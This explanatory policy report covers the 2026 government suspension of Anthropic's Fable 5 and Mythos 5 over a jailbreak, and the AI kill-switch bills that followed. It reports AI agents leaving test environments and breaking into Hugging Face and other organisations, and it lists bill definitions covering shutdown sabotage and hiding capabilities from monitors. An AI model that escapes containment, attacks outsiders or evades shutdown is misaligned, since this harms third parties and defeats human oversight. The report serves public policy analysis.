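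Business customers made the problem harder because many build a model into their own software, which may pass on questions from employees in several countries. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that such indirect use could also count as an export. To let Americans keep using Fable, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of people it never dealt with.

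Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did put more pressure on the government than a ban affecting only foreigners would have. But Anthropic's explanation is convincing for that Friday night, when a single mistake could have been a crime. With several weeks to prepare, Anthropic could probably have checked the staff of some business customers.

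### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, gave the government's side on social media that weekend. In his account, as Fortune (2026) reports it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something with the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei's refusal.

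Lutnick's letter mentioned a different danger, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, quotes nothing from the letter that shows how likely this was. The two concerns are compatible, since Fable would be much more useful to a Chinese intelligence officer who could get around its safeguards.

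Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen the technique find were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

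Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous, even though they come from the company with the most to lose. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done, since a technique that unlocks harmless tasks might also unlock dangerous ones. Anthropic concluded after two weeks of work that it gave access only to routine defensive tasks, but officials could not have known this on Friday afternoon. That uncertainty was a reasonable argument for pausing Fable for a few days while both sides ran tests. A person familiar with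 the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

Anthropic had also spent two months explaining how dangerous this kind of model could be. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

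The company wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power days earlier, provided that outsiders assessed the model and the law guarded against political favouritism.

There was some reason to suspect favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months before, and Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Mythos Preview had clearly beaten GPT-5.5 on the ExploitBench test, which gives the official's claim some support, but the claim doesn't address Anthropic's point that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

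### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no AI company knows how to build these.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what it would take for him to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

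Some reports wrongly say that Fable returned that same day. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026), for example, describes a six-day shutdown followed by checks on users' nationality. But the House members refer in their letter to the model's "continued unavailability", and Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both models were still offline. Anthropic's record dates Fable's return to 1 July.

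The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, while Fable stayed offline. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

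The government first restored the model with fewer safeguards, even though the jailbreak had been in Fable. This may be because it could check the organisations on that model's access list, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

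| From | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| Evening of 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with others to follow |

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. However, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

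The company promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. If both sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have known which tests to run that Friday.

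### How well it worked as a kill switch

The order shows that Washington can get a frontier model switched off on the day it decides to. Anthropic took the models offline about nine hours after the 1 pm call and a little over four and a half hours after the letter. Much of Friday was spent arguing, and a company that agreed with the government could have acted much sooner. This would be fast enough to stop the public from using a dangerous new model for weeks, but too slow to stop an agent that was already inside a bank's network.

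The order was fast but imprecise. The government was worried about one technique for getting around Fable's safeguards, but every customer lost the model for every purpose, including Americans whom the letter did not mention. Approved defenders also lost Mythos 5, although a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards made little difference to a model meant to work without most of them. Anthropic's older models kept running, which limited the disruption. A narrower order might have told Anthropic to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the two sides had tested the technique, leaving Fable available for other work, such as helping people with their tax returns.

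The rule Lutnick cited requires the department to find an unacceptable risk, but not to prove it to anyone before acting. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no review by other agencies was necessary and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

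That is a little awkward, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials will not accept. Even so, the government's best defence would be to publish what its testers found before 5:21 pm on 12 June.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order quickly. It could apply for licences, but the House members had to ask what standard the department would use to grant them. It could also sue, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order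 cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel.

The order lasted 18 days, so a court case that took months would have been little use against it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win in court. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by another law firm, Spencer Fane, is so titled because the settlement left the underlying questions open.

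On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review that Trump had set up that month. Companies are less free to decline the review when they know that an official can block their models by letter. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

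The order hurt America's allies more than its adversaries. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so much of the added effect fell on users elsewhere. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. All the organisations Lutnick approved on 26 June were American. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied defenders and foreign safety institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. A European bank that had planned its defences around an American model would also have learned that Washington could cut off its access overnight.

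The shutdown was possible only because Anthropic controlled access to both models. The order could not have stopped downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or any copy of Mythos 5 stolen on 11 June.

Kimi K2.7, which had reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, stayed available throughout. This was of limited importance in June because no open-weight model could match Mythos 5 on harder attacks. By December, a foreign intelligence service that lost access to Mythos 5 could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

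## Bills and orders that would require a kill switch

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department let Fable 5 back on the market, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The attack came from a company's own agents, whereas in June officials had worried about what people might do with a model. Over the next four months, members of Congress and the governor of California proposed several ways to let officials stop an AI model, but none had become law by early December.

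### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company saying that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The agents used one of OpenAI's GPT models and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections around its training and testing.

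OpenAI had told the agents to hack inside the test, which makes the incident a little less alarming. But OpenAI still failed to contain them, even though it knew they would be hacking.

A government kill switch would probably have made little difference in the attack on Hugging Face. The company announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's. Until someone established that, officials would not have known which company to give orders to. After that, OpenAI could stop its own models without an order. Closer monitoring of the test would have helped more.

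The incident still prompted lawmakers to act, because it gave them a real victim to cite. It also drew attention to a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that "no law guarantees" that AI companies can shut down a system that escapes human control.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu called it "urgent, common sense legislation" to deal with a model that had gone rogue (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But he and Moran had not written it in response to the incident, which may be why it fits the incident badly. The U.S. House of Representatives draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

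### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu and Moran's bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company running the system would also have to offer it to others, for example through a hosted service, and to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The largest American developers would probably meet these tests easily. A new company would be exempt until it had earned that much in a calendar year, however dangerous its model was. A developer that published its model's weights and sold nothing would also be exempt.

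An old system could also stop meeting the cost test if chip time became cheaper, because the bill refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. For example, a system that took 60 million hours of chip time to develop would cost $120 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would apply. At $1 an hour, it would cost $60 million and might no longer count. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, since the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

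The Secretary would have the same 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also mentions an ability to throttle a system, or slow it down. Under the bill, throttling is one of several milder measures that the Secretary only has to consider requiring. Others include disabling one of a model's capabilities and moving work that depends on the model to an earlier version.

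The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build their switches before the standards were available.

### What would have to go wrong

The Secretary could order a company to act only after a "covered incident". Lieu and Moran list four kinds, none of which counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing":

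- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

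The definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not require any risk, so it could cover quite trivial incidents, although Rozen describes such a scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. The garden centres' agent, ordering lawnmowers that nobody wanted, would arguably be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the garden centres intended. If it ran on a covered model, the Secretary could intervene. The bill requires a proportionate response, so shutting down the whole model over unwanted orders would be hard to defend.

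The power is narrow in other ways. Lieu's office says it applies to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary would have to determine that an incident "has occurred". In June, Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get around Fable's safeguards, and nobody had reported that the model had hurt anyone. Lieu's office complained that the government had needed an export law to act that month, but his bill would not have given it another way to do so.

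The bill is harder to apply to the danger that Bartiromo raised with Trump. If criminals used a model to rob a bank, the model would be doing what the criminals intended but not what its developer intended. Once the damage reached $100 million, the attack would probably count as a covered incident. Before that, the Secretary would have to call it a loss of control, which would be open to dispute because the bill does not define "operator". If the criminals counted as operators, the model might be pursuing an intended goal.

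The bill might not even cover the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, which the bill excludes, and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. The testing exclusion is the bigger problem. Lieu and Moran define red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the Secretary could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

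It may matter less that the model was unreleased. The definition of a covered company requires offering a system to outsiders, but the definition of a covered system mentions only development cost. Since OpenAI sells other large models, the Secretary could reasonably claim authority over one it had kept to itself. Congress could settle both questions by adding that an incident counts whenever a system affects computers outside the test.

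### How an order would work

Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require a judge's approval.

The company would have to preserve the model weights and its records of the system's activity, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restart the model later, but it would also leave the weights open to theft.

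A company that wanted to appeal could first ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have two days from the order to do so. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and would have 60 days from the order to do so.

This leaves the company much better placed than Anthropic was that June, when export law gave it few grounds to sue. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order. If the Secretary did not withdraw the order and the court took months, a temporary emergency measure could keep a model off the market until customers had switched to another.

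A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. At the maximum, the larger fine would equal a year's revenue after 25 days for a company that earned $500 million a year, and after 1,000 days for one that earned $20 billion. A large company might therefore worry more about the Attorney General, who could ask a court to make it comply.

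Under one exception, a company would not be in violation if its failure to comply was caused by a technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late report or a faulty form, but it could weaken the bill in an emergency by excusing a company whose kill switch failed, as long as the company repaired the switch in that time.

In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress begins in January. If that does not happen, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be better placed to push for it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House.

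### Kennedy's emergency button

By September, the Hugging Face incident was one of several that worried the public. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left test environments and attacked other organisations, and that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, responded with the AI Emergency Button Act.

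Kennedy wanted to require developers to install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, according to Giella. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports that the duty would apply to companies' superintelligent models. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a developer could avoid such a rule by denying that it had built a superintelligent model, unless the law defined the term. Lieu and Moran's test is crude, but it uses development cost, which an accountant could check.

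On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. News outlets accurately reported that the Senate blocked the bill, but one senator's objection is little evidence of how most senators would have voted.

Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry first and warned that acting before Congress understood the technology could kill innovation.

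His complaint about procedure is convincing. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported only the day before that the bill was coming, and a hearing might have exposed problems like those in Lieu and Moran's definitions. His warning about innovation is weaker, because requiring developers to be able to turn off a product does not stop them from developing it.

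More time might not have helped Kennedy much. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, and Stanciuc reported that senators did not expect his bill or two others on AI to advance. Two weeks later, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

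### What California's order could do

Two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety. His office said the order would advance the creation of a kill switch, but it did not require companies to do anything. It directed two state agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, including a way to require a kill switch.

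In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of the same measures, including a kill switch. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. Newsom is also a likely candidate for president in 2028, and the subject gave him a way to attack Trump, whom he accused of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise the agencies. One of them, the former White House official Jason Goldman, said the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI,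 Anthropic Releases* (2026).

The recommendations improve on Lieu and Moran's bill in two ways. First, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down in an emergency. Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to maintain a switch and CISA to check that an order had worked, but it does not itself require anyone to test the switch beforehand. Second, California would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days, which would probably be too late for officials to respond to an emergency.

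The power to order a shutdown would be narrower in California, because the company would first have to refuse to act. The decision would stay with the people who know the system best as long as they were willing to use the switch. This requirement could also delay a shutdown, since a company that promises to investigate has not clearly refused. The legislature could limit such delays by letting officials set a deadline.

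These recommendations were not law either. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly. Becerra said he wanted to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the recommendations for advancing discussion of issues including independent evaluation.

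Some of the largest AI companies are based in California. If the state ordered one of them to shut down a model, the company might have to stop serving customers everywhere, as Anthropic did in June. Other states might want the same power, and Lieu has used this prospect to argue for a federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that he asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states.

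California also tried to act under existing law. In the week of the recommendations, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to contain its tests and use its own kill switch early, though a lawsuit cannot stop an attack in progress.

### Powers to block a model

Three broader proposals in Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would let the federal government block dangerous models. They are the FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None had become law by 4 December.

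Blocking a model before release is less disruptive than shutting it down later, because no hospital or bank depends on it yet. Officials would also have time to test it. But they would have to predict the harm, whereas Lieu and Moran would have them respond to something that had already happened. A block on release also wouldn't help if a model went wrong after officials had approved it.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases. It would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a delay by the regulator would keep the model off the market. This is close to the licensing that Trump's administration had opposed. Trahan's bill would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make it hard for a company to predict what would get its model blocked.

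Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing one of the models and had not released it. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this better. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a badly contained test, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, so a victim like Hugging Face could seek compensation. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

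The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, first introduced the FRONTIER Act in a form that would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan proposed in November to override only weaker state laws. Under that proposal, California could keep its 48-hour deadline even if Congress chose 15 days.

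The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that published summaries leave open.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | No fixed deadline for a shutdown | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
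| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers would have to install the switch | An emergency | — | — |
| Newsom's September order | Nobody, since it only asked agencies for advice | None | Advice due in 59 days | None needed |
| California's November recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency involving a dangerous system | Immediately | — |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | The federal government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations of the model | Before release under MONITOR; after 18 months for most SAFE AI measures | — |

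### Who should hold the switch

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier wrote in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill specifies who would use it and lets the Secretary choose between suspending one account and shutting down a whole system. The bill is weakest on when to use the switch, because almost any malfunction of a covered model could count as a loss-of-control scenario.

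A vague trigger makes the power easier to abuse. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, so in practice the president would control the switch too. Suppose an AI company refuses a military contract, and a month later one of its agents makes a minor purchasing error. The Secretary could call this a loss of control and suspend the model while CISA investigates. A court might eventually find the order disproportionate, but by then the company could have lost many of its customers. This scenario is plausible because a federal judge had already found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

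Supporters can reply that the government already has a cruder switch. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline in June without publishing its evidence. The Lieu-Moran bill would require a proportionate order, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. These are improvements, but the bill would leave the older power in place. An official who could not show that a covered incident had occurred could still send a letter under export law. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls for domestic emergencies to get the full benefit of the new safeguards.

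Another option is to leave the decision to the companies. Their engineers can see what a model is doing and can stop it in minutes, while an official has to find out what is happening and consult two colleagues. But a company loses money whenever its model is off, and it may be embarrassed to admit losing control. The argument for a government power is strongest when a company knows about the danger and will not act, which is the situation California's advisers chose.

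A judge would be more independent than a cabinet secretary but would usually know less about AI and might take longer. Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary act at once and making the order lapse after a week unless a judge renewed it. The Secretary could still respond to an attack on a bank the same night, and a company facing a poorly justified or political order would lose days of business instead of months.

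### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown could do more harm than the malfunction that prompted it. Suppose a faulty agent is costing one company $1 million a day, and 10,000 other businesses would each lose $500 a day without the model. Shutting the model down for everyone would save the company $1 million a day but cost the other businesses $5 million. Suspending only the account running the agent would prevent the same loss without affecting the other businesses.

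The bill only partly addresses the harm a shutdown could cause. The Secretary would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies' switches, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh what a shutdown would do to, for example, a hospital that uses the model to schedule its ambulances. Adding that requirement would be simple, and it would also discourage officials from shutting down a whole model when suspending an account would be enough.

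TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts, so that they can stop a system themselves. A customer that can disconnect one agent has less need of a federal order, but it still needs a backup in case someone else stops the model. The backup could be an older model or staff who still know how to do the job. One that doesn't depend on the same developer would remain available if an order covered all of that developer's models.

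### Models outside a government's reach

Neither a federal nor a California order could stop an open-weight model that someone had downloaded abroad. Lieu and Moran's bill would let CISA investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but a Chinese developer could ignore a fine unless it had money or customers in America.

This limits what a national kill switch can do, but it is a poor reason not to have one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an American company's models, as did many of the services whose failure would hurt Americans most. A law that covered only those models would still cover much of the danger, just as American aviation rules are useful even though they do not apply to every aircraft.

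The argument is more persuasive in Britain, which depends heavily on American models. According to the objection quoted in the headline of Hale's report on the British government's refusal, people would still be "steamrolled" by American superintelligence. Turning off British models would do little to prevent that.

Britain could still require its own banks and hospitals to be able to disconnect an American model. If an agent were emptying customers' accounts, a British bank could then stop it without waiting for help from the US or California government. The requirement would not protect banks and hospitals from a hostile system attacking from abroad.

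## What Trump and the White House said and did afterwards

In the weeks after the Bartiromo interview, the White House argued about whether the government should test powerful models before companies release them. This was a milder idea than the bills in Congress, which would let an official stop a model that had gone wrong.

### An FDA for AI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The centre could test models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let it test what a model could do for someone who got around them. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

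Trump's remark probably had little to do with these agreements. They were voluntary, and the centre had renegotiated them from older partnerships to fit the July 2025 Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, went much further the next day. He said the White House was studying an order that would allow new models to reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Hassett was describing a licence, since the FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.

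Hassett's colleagues quickly backed away from this. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Tech Policy Press adds that she also reportedly played down his comments inside the administration. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired Trump's council of science advisers, said the real problem was that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone.

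Sacks's forecast was good, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But it also supports testing, because if Chinese models will soon be able to do what the best American ones can do now, testing the American ones gives officials several months' warning.

Some officials may also have wanted an order to help win votes in Congress for the White House's plan to override state AI laws. Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reports that an order could have had that effect. An industry source said Democrats had become more willing to negotiate since hearing that Trump might require vetting.

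The administration had at least three camps. TechCentral.ie describes Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael at the Pentagon as hawks who feared that criminals would abuse the technology or that China would get it. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. The accelerationists wanted as few obstacles to AI development as possible. According to Semafor, they included members of the vice president's staff and officials at the National Economic Council, which Hassett directed.

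### The order Trump would not sign

Bessent's side seemed to have won by Wednesday 20 May, when the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes what a leaked draft of the order would have done.

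Most of the draft directed the government to protect its own computers. It also let developers ask whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities passed a threshold based on secret tests led by the National Security Agency. If it was, the developer could let the government use it for up to 90 days before release, so that people could find and repair flaws in important software first. Participation was voluntary, and the draft said that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing.

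The calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came in the last hours before the ceremony. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source also called the order "something doomers wanted", referring to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

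That is a strange description of the order's supporters. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's movement had written to the president days earlier to ask for much stricter, mandatory tests.

In the Oval Office that day, Trump gave his reason for cancelling the signing. In a recording played in *Trump cancels AI executive order signing* (Shivaram, 2026), he says that America is leading China and everybody else, and that he does not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Five weeks earlier, in April, he had boasted of the same lead without using it as a reason to refuse a control. He said "There should be" and then added "but let me say we're leading in AI".

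The draft faced better objections than the fear of doomers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer took part and used the full 90 days, government testers would have about six models to examine at a time. Officials would also help choose which partners got early access, and everyone else would be less prepared for new attacks.

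Frazier and Rozenshtein thought these drawbacks were worth accepting. They argued that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through informal channels and improvise under pressure when a serious threat came. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 17 days after their article appeared, looks a lot like what they predicted. But the cancellation of the ceremony can't have contributed much to it, because Trump had signed a version of the order by then and officials had not yet finished the process it called for.

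### The order he did sign

Trump signed the new version on 2 June, twelve days after he refused the old one. The two texts were nearly identical (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. The new version would give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It would also require the government to consult the Commerce Secretary.

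The shorter period addresses part of Trump's objection. Moonshot matched Mythos 5 about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If American companies are roughly seven months ahead, a 90-day wait could take up three of those months, and a 30-day wait only one. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company can work on its next model while officials test the last one. Shorter reviews would also reduce Chilson's backlog from about six models at a time to two.

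The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addressed Bartiromo's worry more than her kill switch, through cybersecurity measures that would not help anyone stop a model. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It told the Department of Homeland Security to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers.

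Sacks praised the signed version. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, so it could not become an FDA for AI. The text is weaker than that, stating only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. A later clause leaves agencies with whatever authority other laws give them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

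### "We're looking at controls"

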